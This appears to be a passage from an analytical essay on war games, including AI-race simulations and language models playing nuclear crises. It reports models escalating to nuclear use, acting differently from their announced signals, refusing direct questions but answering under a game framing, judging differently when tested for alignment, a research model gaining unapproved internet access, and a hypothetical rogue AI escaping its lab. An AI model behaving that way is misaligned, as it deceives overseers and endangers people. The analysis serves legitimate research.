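Participants in other war games say they repeatedly reached a more specific prediction, that Iran would answer a major attack by closing the Strait of Hormuz. American officials had played out a war with Iran for years, including at the Pentagon. Dennis Ross, a senior official under Barack Obama, recalled that players turned to the strait first "without exception". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (2026), which first appeared in The New York Times, collected these accounts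 three months into the war.

The players were right about the closure, but Pentagon planners were partly wrong about how Iran would carry it out. They expected Iran to lay dozens or hundreds of mines, but it used few and relied mainly on missiles and cheap drones.

This mistake mattered because it gave officials a reason to doubt a correct warning. Mines can sink anyone's ship, so mining the strait would also have stopped Iran's own oil exports. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had called such a move "economic suicide" in 2025. But missiles and drones let Iran choose its targets, and its own oil continued to pass for weeks, until the United States imposed a blockade in April.

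The White House said it had prepared for the closure and destroyed many mines and more than 40 minelaying vessels. Those attacks may be one reason Iran used so few mines. If so, the government blocked the method its planners had foreseen, and Iran used another. An AI company could make the same mistake if it secured its models against the kind of theft shown in a game but left an easier route open.

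These accounts are recollections from after the event, and there is no complete public record to check them against. The prediction also depends on what counts as a major attack. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, but Iran left the strait open. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst who had run some of these games, attributed the difference to the aim of the 2026 attack, which was to overthrow the government. That seems plausible, but forecasters would deserve credit for the distinction only if they had made it beforehand.

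This danger was clear without a war game. For two decades Iran had threatened to close the strait, and about two weeks before the war its forces held an exercise there called "Smart Control of the Strait of Hormuz".

### The managers who disbelieved themselves

Contact Energy, a private electricity generator in New Zealand, had a forecast that its managers could have used. In 1999 the government was about to split its remaining generator into three competing companies, and Contact wanted to know how they would all behave in the new wholesale market. Contact's executives played the managers of the generating companies in a series of simulated trading sessions.

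They didn't believe the result, because their behaviour in the role-play contradicted their beliefs about how companies in the market should and would act. They ignored the result and turned to game theory, which didn't help. The role-play "had already foretold the future", a Contact manager told Green in 2000, "as we were to find out to our cost".

In some ways this is better evidence than the military cases. The players knew the industry, the forecast came before the event, and the result contradicted what well-informed people expected. The case also suggests that people may not be able to predict their own behaviour until they are competing with someone. But the story rests on one interview with one manager, and Green's article omits what the players did, how the market behaved and how much the mistake cost. The case is weak evidence by itself, though it is a good reason to run experiments,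 as Green did.

### The games nobody counts

All of these cases are famous or in print because something happened afterwards. Nobody has a reason to write an article about a game that predicted a war that never came.

Suppose government agencies ran 500 games over 20 years and each game produced ten checkable claims. If 5% of the claims came true by luck alone, there would be 250 successes, and a writer could easily find five striking examples among them even if the players had no foresight. The examples are informative only if someone also counts the other 4,750 claims.

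How well war games seem to have predicted Iran's behaviour in the Iran war depends on which games a person remembers. They look accurate to someone who remembers only the Hormuz games, but not to someone who remembers only RAND's 1996 exercise, in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks.

Secrecy makes the selection worse, because people seldom spend years trying to get a report on a game in which nothing remarkable happened. Jones learned of Van Riper's report from a newspaper article in which Van Riper had called the exercise rigged. Jones requested the report in 2013 and waited 11 years for it.

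Nobody has counted all war games and their results, so there is no general success rate to apply to AI games. A defence ministry could make a modest count by listing every game it ran in one year and having two readers extract the predictions before anyone knew the outcomes. Five years later, other people could score the predictions. The readers would have to include the dull predictions, and the ministry would have to keep the records of games it found embarrassing.

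### AI games and events to December 2026

The AI games have had less time to be proved right or wrong. Intelligence Rising is the easiest to check against events, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues published a list of patterns that recurred in games run up to July 2024. RAND's exercises are harder to check this way. Its Robot Insurgency scenario described an attack in late 2025 or early 2026 that did not happen, but RAND had offered the scenario as preparation, not as a forecast.

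Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that experts in international relations would have expected many of their patterns, but don't say which. The last column below is therefore a judgement about what a well-informed observer could have predicted in mid-2024 without playing the games.

| Pattern in the games | Mark in December 2026 | Predictable without a game? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments respond to AI late | Borne out in the US Congress | Yes |
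| A change from a Democratic to a Republican president disrupts AI policy | Borne out within the United States | Yes |
| Companies compete for researchers, data and computing power | Borne out | Yes, it was already happening |
| Companies close to transformative AI neglect safety until the end or try not to pay for it alone | Contradicted as worded | Mostly |
| Cooperation usually comes from above | Too vague to score | Mostly |
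| The side that is losing the race attacks the leader | Too vague to score | In outline |

All three patterns that events have confirmed were predictable without a game. Late regulation was predictable because regulators had been slow to deal with cars and social media, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues themselves point out. By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, and none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The European Union passed a broad AI law in 2024, but the game has no European team.

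The election pattern also came true quickly. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. But the Republican platform of July 2024 had promised this, so anyone who had read it could predict the revocation by predicting who would win. The study also claims that such changes tend to end badly for the world, which is too broad to judge as right or wrong.

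The competition for resources was hardly a prediction, because the study itself describes technology companies in 2024 buying enormous numbers of the specialised chips used to train AI models.

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 differed from that of the companies in the games, which neglected safety or would not make sacrifices for it unless their rivals did too. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as OpenAI describes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

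A company that pauses on its own is sacrificing progress for safety, so the pattern is wrong as worded if 2026 counts as close to transformative AI. The contradiction is narrow, because eleven days set OpenAI back much less than a year would, and a company that has just had such an incident has its own reasons to stop. The pauses also don't contradict the study's starker finding that no team which had developed transformative AI delayed deploying it over safety. OpenAI paused its research and didn't have to hold back a finished system while a rival prepared to release one.

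The same events bear on the finding that cooperation usually requires a government to nationalise a company or form a partnership with it. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, November 2026).

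Anthropic replied four days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan published the company's results on the measure OpenAI had suggested, which is how well a model predicts text. He offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate.

This initiative counts somewhat against the pattern because it came from companies when Congress still hadn't passed a law. But a proposal and a critical reply aren't an agreement, and players in the games also spent a lot of time telling one another that safety was important. The study doesn't specify whether a voluntary limit without inspections would count as cooperation, so supporters and critics of the game could both claim to be right.

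A more specific version could be scored. For example, the designers could predict that no two leading American AI companies will sign an agreement with outside inspections before the end of 2027 unless a government requires it. If OpenAI and Anthropic then signed one voluntarily, the prediction would be wrong.

Attacks on the leader are the most serious pattern and the hardest to check against events. The study gives no rate for them, and they are supposed to happen only when deployment is imminent, so the absence of one so far tells us very little. Thucydides thought Sparta went to war because it feared the growth of Athens, so the less obvious part of the finding is that the leader's careful safety work did not prevent these attacks. Role-plays with former Chinese and American officials could test this now by varying how much each side knows about the other's safety work.

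## Language models as players and umpires

Comparing two versions of a war game can take 180 runs, and former officials can seldom spare an afternoon to play. A language model can play as many times as the budget allows. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) estimate that language models can complete hundreds of runs in hours, while human players would need months to complete dozens. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

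Machine players also let researchers change one condition and keep everything else the same, which they can't do with people because no two groups are identical. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models each led an imaginary country in a dispute with its neighbour. Each side chose a level of pressure in every round, from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (launch nuclear weapons), though only the model's country had nuclear weapons. The researchers compared decisions in round 10 after identical earlier rounds, so only the language of the prompt differed. Asking in Japanese made some models less likely to recommend a strike. The result is also a warning about using models as players, because the language of a briefing has no bearing on whether a nuclear strike is wise.

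### How a model plays or rules on a game

To use a model as a player, the organisers write a prompt that describes its role, the situation and the moves it can make. The model replies with a move. A program combines all the players' moves, works out the results and puts them into the next prompt. The simplest games offer a menu of moves. In open-ended games, players can describe any action in ordinary language, so an umpire has to rule on it. *Shall We Play a Game? Language Models for Open-ended Wargames* (Matlin, Riedl and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 studies of AI in war games and classified them partly by how much creativity the players and umpires were allowed.

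A second model can act as umpire. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) tested whether models would become corrupt when they played government institutions such as a treasury and a parliament. The umpire could only respond to what the players did and couldn't introduce temptations. It also stopped any player from dictating another's actions. A separate model then marked the transcripts for corruption against written criteria, so no model marked its own behaviour. This division of work is better than having one person run the game, rule on the moves and write the report, though it helps less if all the models learned similar habits in training.

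A model umpire can also rule on the same moves many times without remembering its earlier rulings, which a human facilitator can't do. In games with human players, organisers could submit the same written moves to one model 100 times, and then to several other models, to see how often the rulings differ. If an attempt to steal an AI model succeeded in 90% of one umpire's rulings and 30% of another's, they would know that the ending depended heavily on which model was umpire.

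Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment, and Andrew Reddie, one of the designers of SIGNAL, would mostly keep models in supporting roles. *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) suggests using models to write scenario updates between rounds, check scenarios for contradictions before play, and search hundreds of pages of notes for patterns. None of these tasks requires a model to behave like a human leader, and a person can check the work.

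### The first comparisons with people

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models make military and foreign-policy decisions for imaginary nations, while another model generated the consequences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the most aggressive and least predictable model was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which teaches a model to give answers people prefer.

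That experiment had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine*, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. In a two-move game, the experts played advisers to the American president during a confrontation near Taiwan between a US carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all made by OpenAI, played the same game, with one model writing a whole team's discussion and decisions. Each model played 80 games in each version of the experiment.

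The players could take 21 actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them at rates that weren't statistically significantly different from the experts', compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were less like the experts. The models did better at showing which conditions mattered. Lamparth and colleagues varied the accuracy of a new AI weapon, the training of its crew and whether China wanted to escalate. In eight of the nine comparisons (three models on three conditions), the model agreed with the experts on whether the condition had an effect. This is encouraging, but in five of those eight, neither the model nor the experts showed a detectable effect, which can easily happen with small samples.

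The simulated discussions were much less convincing. Team members made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to argue their way to an agreement. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". They also described some teams as made up entirely of strict pacifists and others entirely of aggressive sociopaths, and found no significant difference in what the teams did. Simulations like these therefore can't show how a change of president would affect a crisis.

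### Twenty-one nuclear crises

These models made only a few decisions and never faced an opponent who could learn from them. In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London set models against each other in much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since then, so the results describe outdated systems.

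The models led two nuclear-armed superpowers. One had better technology but weaker conventional forces, and the other had a leader with a taste for risk. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from about 30 options, described only in words, that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate an accident, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

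Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline. The win counts in the table exclude games in which a model played against itself, but the nuclear figures include them.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
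| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

Payne reports that both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert, in 95% of games. League and Dawson, like Panda and Reddie, instead write that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. Tactical use may have been that common, because Payne's table counts it separately for each player, and the share of games in which at least one player used a weapon could be higher. All-out war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the program's accident rule escalated an attack that was already severe.

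More surprisingly, no model made a concession in any game, even when it was losing badly. Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of moves. After 268 nuclear threats and attacks, the other side reduced its level of violence only 25% of the time.

Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but when it moved towards nuclear weapons it often went further than it had announced. Gemini did what it had announced only half the time. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against another model when there was no deadline. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won most of them. In one game, it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack just before time ran out.

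If deadlines made no difference, the chance that all six of GPT-5.2's wins would fall in the eight games with deadlines would be about 3% (28 of the 924 ways to place six wins among 12 games). Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but something else in those games may explain the wins. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios and acknowledges that their effect can't be fully separated from that of the rest of the scenario. Giving the same models the same crisis with and without a deadline would be an easy way to settle the question.

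Payne describes Gemini as a "madman" that used unpredictability as a strategy. The briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, which accounts for some of this behaviour. It can't account for all of it, because each model played that leader at least once, in a game against itself, and GPT-5.2 never adopted the strategy.

### Does the escalation come from the model or the game?

Panda and Reddie think the models escalate because of their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on being believed, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on public text would learn the threats without the doubts. The same problem might make models too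 optimistic about AI companies, which talk a great deal about safety in public.

League and Dawson suspect that the game is responsible instead. They ran their own game about a crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, and let the machine players set their own goals and write their own moves. The players avoided war, and they avoided it again in a second version that gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

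They ran each version only a few times and say that they can't tell which explanation is right. Their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways, because Payne's players had goals and a menu and theirs did not. They therefore propose running four versions of one scenario with one model, varying whether the players have a menu and whether they receive a goal. About 90 runs of each version, or 360 in all, would give them a good chance of detecting a fall in nuclear use from 70% to 50%. The experiment is well worth running because a government could make an AI adviser safer by changing its instructions if the goal causes the escalation, but new instructions might not be enough if the training text causes it.

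Other results show that the game's design matters. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports simulations that mostly ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining, whereas every one of Payne's games had a winner. Even rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed models' decisions in earlier research cited in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026).

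Running one model thousands of times can't reveal a bias that is present in every run. League and Dawson compare this to a butcher who rests a thumb on the scale: weighing the steak 100 times gives a very precise wrong answer. The formula for runs that share a facilitator shows how quickly extra runs lose their value. If *ρ*, the similarity between runs by the same model, is 0.2, then 1,000 runs by one model count as:

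1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.2) ≈ 5 independent runs

Dividing the same 1,000 runs equally among ten models would give about 48. The 0.2 is invented. Ten models trained on much the same text may also share a bias that no number of runs would expose. Only a comparison with something outside the models, such as human players or real events, could reveal it.

### Machines in a race to build AI

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026) compared models with people in a simple version of the AI race. In each round, two companies simultaneously choose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe adds 1 to a company's progress and Unsafe adds 1.5. Unsafe also gives a higher immediate payoff, whatever the rival does. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The company ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, or the two share it if they are tied.

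A winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned. The chance of this is:

chance of setback = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe

The maximum risk is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. Suppose it is 90% and the race lasts nine rounds. If both companies always choose Safe, they tie and earn 59 each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, it wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, so it earns about 99 on average and its rival gets 8.6. If both always choose Unsafe, they earn 6.8 each on average. Each company therefore has a strong incentive to choose Unsafe occasionally, but both lose most of their earnings if they keep trying to outdo each other.

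The human players came from an earlier experiment by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also co-wrote the study. Over the first five rounds, these players chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. An organiser could therefore make the race look fairly safe or very dangerous just by choosing a different company's model.

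GPT-5.4-nano came within two points of the human average, but it didn't play like a person. Pham and colleagues identified 11 common patterns in the sequences of moves. People used all 11, whereas about half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of them. Nearly all the games played by the two Claude models fitted just two patterns, each beginning with both companies choosing Safe. People reacted mainly to the rival's last move, while GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on who was ahead. A researcher who checked only the average would have picked GPT-5.4-nano as the best substitute for people and been misled about how people respond to a rival.

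In versions with three to five companies, a sentence about the chief executive's attitude to risk had a large effect on GPT-5-nano. When leading, the model chose Unsafe 6% of the time as a cautious executive and 63% as a bold one. The cautious executive took more risks when behind, and the bold one took more when ahead. The pacifists and sociopaths of 2024, by contrast, all behaved alike. This sensitivity to the prompt creates a different problem, because the result depends heavily on how the organisers imagine a chief executive.

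Pham and colleagues also checked whether a model understood the game, which few designers do. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven they compared with people. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. Its choices also changed when the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and told the story differently. Much stronger models might pass these tests, but a model that fails them can still produce sensible-looking moves, so organisers should test every model before they interpret its play.

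This is the most informative simulation of an AI race with machine players so far, largely because it includes human players and these checks. But it leaves out most of what makes the real race worrying. The companies can't negotiate, steal from each other or inspect each other, no government can intervene, and a setback harms only the winner. A real AI disaster could harm everyone, which might make companies more careful or governments more likely to stop them.

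### What people bring to a game

Margo Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever run a matrix game, a type of war game that depends heavily on discussion, as well as a professional does. Cohen points out that people have grudges and favourites, and forget things. A language model also knows much more than even the best-informed official, which makes it a worse stand-in for one. Cohen also doubts that a model would keep a secret.

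Designers can imitate some of these weaknesses. Payne's program made the models' memories of earlier turns fade, except for memories of serious betrayals. But Payne decided what they forgot, and Cohen argues that nobody knows the right pattern. Little is lost if models don't hold grudges against the facilitator, since a real president wouldn't either. Grudges between leaders matter more, and designers can describe them in a prompt only if they already know about them.

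The objection gets stronger as models improve. Matlin and colleagues expect AI to surpass human experts at strategic planning one day. A model that good might resolve a simulated crisis in a way no real cabinet would think of, and a government that relied on the simulation would then underestimate the danger.

League and Dawson reply that machine players should be compared with the people who actually play war games, whose biases vary from day to day and are hard to measure. Organisers can give a model a specified background, run it again under a different rule and save everything it writes, though its stated reasons may not be its real ones. Human play sometimes supports the models' results. The RUSI article reports similar conclusions from human tabletop exercises and from models, namely that leaders are most likely to use nuclear weapons when a threat is critical but doesn't endanger the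 state's existence. One person ran and interpreted both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had done the work.

Language models seem most useful as players for testing a game before people play it. The designers of Intelligence Rising could have models play the last turn 500 times with no reward for second place and 500 times with one. If attacks on the leader were much rarer with the reward, the designers would have a good reason to run the same comparison in their few human games. If the models turned out to be wrong, the designers would lose a few days of work, but no policy would have been based on the error.

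Models can also play against people, so the game still includes human decisions. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game about an Arctic crisis, held in November 2025, in which an off-the-shelf AI system played the adversary against defence attachés from NATO countries. The organisers wanted to know whether the system could behave credibly as a state, which specialists on the real adversary can judge to some extent. Defense One (2025) argued that AI is safest to use in war games on familiar topics, where people can cross-check the results, and riskiest in a completely new game about a poorly understood problem. Most games about transformative AI are in the riskier group.

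### Letting an AI play the AI

A language model may be better suited to playing an AI system than to playing a president. After trying to play a superintelligence, Steven Adler pointed out that no person can do it convincingly. League and Dawson argue that people and AI will probably make future decisions together, so a war game without AI would be missing one of the decision-makers. Panda and Reddie define war games as a way to study human thinking, but accept that games between models can provide evidence about the models.

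If a ministry plans to use a particular model as an adviser, that model is the best one to play the adviser in a game. But it may behave differently in a game than at work. Several of the models asked about nuclear strikes refused to answer a direct question and took part only when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that testing a model for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as people intend, can itself change the model's judgements. A game could therefore make a model look more or less dangerous than it is.

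Today's models are also stand-ins for a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, and they may repeat familiar stories. In League and Dawson's games about the Napoleonic Wars, the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model asked to play a rogue AI has plenty of novels and films to copy. If it tries to escape from its laboratory, it may have worked out that strategy from its position in the game, or it may just be following the usual plot.

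Organisers can still use current models to test claims about current people, such as Thomas Kwa's doubt that real AI advisers would be as persuasive as those in the AI 2027 exercise. Some groups could get advice from a model with a secret goal, and others from a person with the same goal. The organisers could then count how often each kind of adviser changed players' minds, so nobody would have to rule on how persuasive an AI is.

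## How playing changes what participants believe

Unlike language models, human players remember what they learned after a war game ends. Many designers care more about these lessons than about data. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as mainly a teaching game, and Avin and colleagues hoped that it would "promote shared visions for beneficial AI". Such a game can be worth running even if researchers learn nothing new from it, provided that the players' beliefs become more accurate.

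### What players and facilitators report

Players who publish accounts usually say the experience affected them, though people who found a game dull seldom write about it. Adler valued learning what it is like to try to succeed as a misaligned AI, but already believed that nobody knows how to make AI behave as intended.

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising have seen many more players. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players' beliefs can change a lot, which they hadn't expected when they began. Players became more willing to discuss transformative AI as a real possibility, and more aware that other people's plans could defeat their own. In the first turns they worried mostly about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, and later about catastrophes. Part of this shift comes from the rules, which make more dangerous technology available as the game goes on. The facilitators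 say that these are only their impressions from talking to players during and just after games.

The facilitators' own beliefs changed too. They became more worried about war, felt the uncertainty of AI's future more viscerally, and came to respect the role chance could play. They had watched die rolls determine dozens of simulated futures, but they had also decided when to roll and what the numbers meant. A facilitator can easily mistake the results of such rulings for experience of the real world.

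The organisers' surveys of players before and after games should provide better evidence, and CSER promised papers based on them "shortly". In June 2024 Technology Strategy Roleplay reported that it had not yet formally published its evaluations, which went back to 2019, and that a paper on players' attitudes, knowledge and behaviour was in preparation. No results appear to be public as of late 2026. The charity estimates that about 150 people played in the 18 months its report covers, which is enough to detect even a fairly small average change if most answered both surveys.

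### Better evidence from other games

The closest large study is of World Climate, a game in which players represent countries or blocs at the UN climate talks and negotiate emissions cuts. A computer model called C-ROADS then calculates how much warming would occur under their pledges. The first pledges always fall short of the target, which surprises many players, and the players then negotiate again.

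*Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed players before and after 39 sessions, which had 2,042 participants across eight countries. Afterwards, players knew more about climate change, felt more urgency and hope, and were more motivated to learn and act. Americans who opposed government regulation of markets gained at least as much as those who supported it. Some sessions were a compulsory part of unrelated courses, so the results don't come only from people who chose to attend.

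Players whose sense of urgency grew most also tended to show the largest increase in their intention to act. Gains in knowledge were not linked to that increase. This is encouraging for anyone with a true message, but urgency might motivate people just as well if the message were false. The surveys also only compared players' answers before and after the game, so a good lecture of the same length might have had a similar effect.

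Experiments with a comparison group suggest that games have some advantage. *A Meta-Analysis of the Cognitive and Motivational Effects of Serious Games* (Wouters et al., 2013) pooled studies that compared educational computer games with conventional teaching. Players scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on tests of learning, so the average player did better than about 61% of the people taught conventionally. The advantage was slightly larger on later tests of retention. But these games mostly taught subjects with known answers, whereas nobody knows how China would respond to an American superintelligence.

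### Imagined events seem more likely

Imagining an event can make it seem more probable, even when people learn nothing new about it. Before the American presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought its imagined winner was more likely to win than the other group did. Carroll (1978) reported this in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, along with a similar result for a college football team's season.

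Imagination can also change what people do. In one experiment in *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance*, Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter (1982) told some householders in Arizona about the benefits of cable television and asked others to picture themselves enjoying those benefits. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47% of the second. Players in a war game have to imagine far more than this, for several hours, and other people respond to whatever they imagine.

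A game that makes AI risk easier to picture may correct players' underestimates of it, but it can also lead them to overestimate it, and the exercise gives them no way to tell when they have gone too far. In a 1985 experiment by Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues, people who tried to imagine having a disease with vague, unfamiliar symptoms thought themselves less likely to catch it. This gives some support to the idea that people underestimate AI risk because they find it hard to picture, since a danger that is hard to imagine may well seem less likely than it is.

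Working through scenarios can distort experts' judgment too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which specialists considered possible futures for Canada and Japan. They found each possibility more plausible as they considered it in detail, and the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one. The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and are usually the better forecasters. Organisers of war games would presumably want such open-minded people to take part.

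In an invented example that shows the error, an official divides the future into three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen by 2035, and then works through a detailed scenario for each.

| Outcome by 2035 | Before | After | After, rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds transformative AI | 50% | 55% | 39% |
| Somebody builds it without a catastrophe | 40% | 60% | 43% |
| Somebody builds it and a catastrophe follows | 10% | 25% | 18% |
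| Total | 100% | 140% | 100% |

If the official bought a ticket on each of the three outcomes at these new prices, and the winning ticket paid $1, the official would spend $1.40 to get back $1. Dividing each figure by 1.4 makes them add up to 100%, but the official's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is still 18%, up from 10%, without any new evidence.

Most AI games explore only one or two futures, which makes the error harder to notice. A player who plays through the catastrophe may come away believing that its chance is 25% and never reconsider the other two probabilities. A policy that halves the risk would then seem two and a half times as valuable as before. Organisers could catch some of these errors by asking players for the probability of every outcome, including the uneventful ones that nobody played.

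Events in a game can raise or lower players' estimates of how likely those events are in reality. In 2018 and 2019, researchers ran a role-play about climate tipping points, mostly for scientists and campaigners, and surveyed 42 players before and after. The game began with coral reefs already past their tipping point, and the organisers told players that many scientists believe this is the case. The share of players who thought it virtually certain rose from 13% to 53%. A digital dice roll determined whether Arctic summer sea ice was lost, and it was lost in fewer than half the workshops. Players rated this loss as less likely after the game than before, although the dice rolls gave no evidence about the real ice. The researchers had not intended this effect.

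The same researchers had reason to distrust impressions from the debriefing. Most players who spoke there said they had become more concerned, but average concern in the surveys rose only from 4.46 to 4.62 out of 5, a change that could easily be chance. Most players were so worried before the game that the scale left little room to record an increase. Intelligence Rising has often had similar audiences, so its surveys could have the same problem.

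### Does a game about a race teach people to race?

Many AI games are about a race, which matters if players come to believe what they experience. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* reports that even some people who think powerful AI can be safe worry that treating its development as a race will push companies towards dangerous choices. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had similarly warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that the language of a race could encourage companies and governments to neglect safety. An official who has spent four hours trying to beat China in a game may find it natural to keep treating AI development as a race when they return to work.

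The name of a game alone can change how people play it. In *The Name of the Game*, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) had people play a game in which each player gained by betraying the other, but both did better if both cooperated than if both betrayed. They called it the Wall Street Game for some players and the Community Game for others. About twice as many people cooperated in the Community Game, although the rules and payoffs were identical. This shows that a competitive frame affects decisions during play, but not that players stay more competitive afterwards.

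The designers of Intelligence Rising say that players learn how badly races end. Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios that he would like to show the game to members of the Trump administration, to help them realise that "there has to be some sort of coordination". There are hints that this can happen. In some games a team began pushing for safety only halfway through, perhaps because its players had begun to see the danger. But this change took place within a game, and no team delayed a finished system over safety.

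Players can also draw opposite lessons from the same disaster. In one online run, the teams agreed to stop most research that would make AI more capable. An American player, alarmed by China's growing cyber power, then let Alphabet break the agreement. Alphabet went further than it had promised, China attacked, and the United States ended up close to collapse. The American player concluded that letting a rival win would have been better than risking everyone losing, and was disturbed by how easily they had given up cooperation for a slim chance of winning.

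The player representing China, who had played before, made secret moves from the first round and concluded that leaders who conceal some of their intentions can outmaneuver leaders who openly mean well. One run proves little about players in general, but it shows that players can reach a bad ending without learning the lesson the designers want. The rules may have encouraged that player's conclusion, since one team could win or everyone could lose, but the teams couldn't win together. The American player wished for a version that allowed a shared win.

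### A study that could settle it

Researchers could randomly assign people to one of three groups. The first would play an ordinary race game. The second would play the same game without the language of a race and with a shared victory for teams that reach a safe agreement. The third would spend the same four hours reading and discussing the same facts about AI. Participants should include people who aren't already worried about AI, so that their concern has room to rise.

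Everyone would give probabilities for a complete set of outcomes beforehand, immediately afterwards and six months later. They would also forecast some events due within those six months, to test whether playing had made them more accurate or only more alarmed. At the end, each would divide a real grant between speeding up their own country's AI and developing ways to verify an international agreement, in a task that didn't mention the game. The results would strongly support the critics if players of the race game gave more to speed than the readers did, and the designers if they gave more to verification. A difference between the two games would show how much the framing and scoring contribute.

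To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, the study would need about 175 people in each group if their answers were independent. But people at the same table influence one another. With eight players per game and a correlation (*ρ*) of 0.1 between their answers, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, to about 300 people in each group, or 37 games of each version. Technology Strategy Roleplay recorded 19 games in 18 months, so several organisations would probably have to work together.

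### When a game may persuade

Using a game to persuade people is legitimate if something besides the game supports the lesson. World Climate meets this condition because its lesson that early pledges fall short comes from C-ROADS, a climate model that closely reproduces climate records since 1850 and the projections of more complex models. Players can change the model's assumptions and see how the results change, so even someone who thinks the role-play is silly can check the claim about warming.

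Some lessons from AI games are easier to check than others. If executives have their model stolen in a game, their company can hire experts to try to steal the real one. There is no comparable check on the lesson that a country losing the AI race will attack the country in the lead, so a facilitator should present it as a possibility to investigate, however often it has happened in games.

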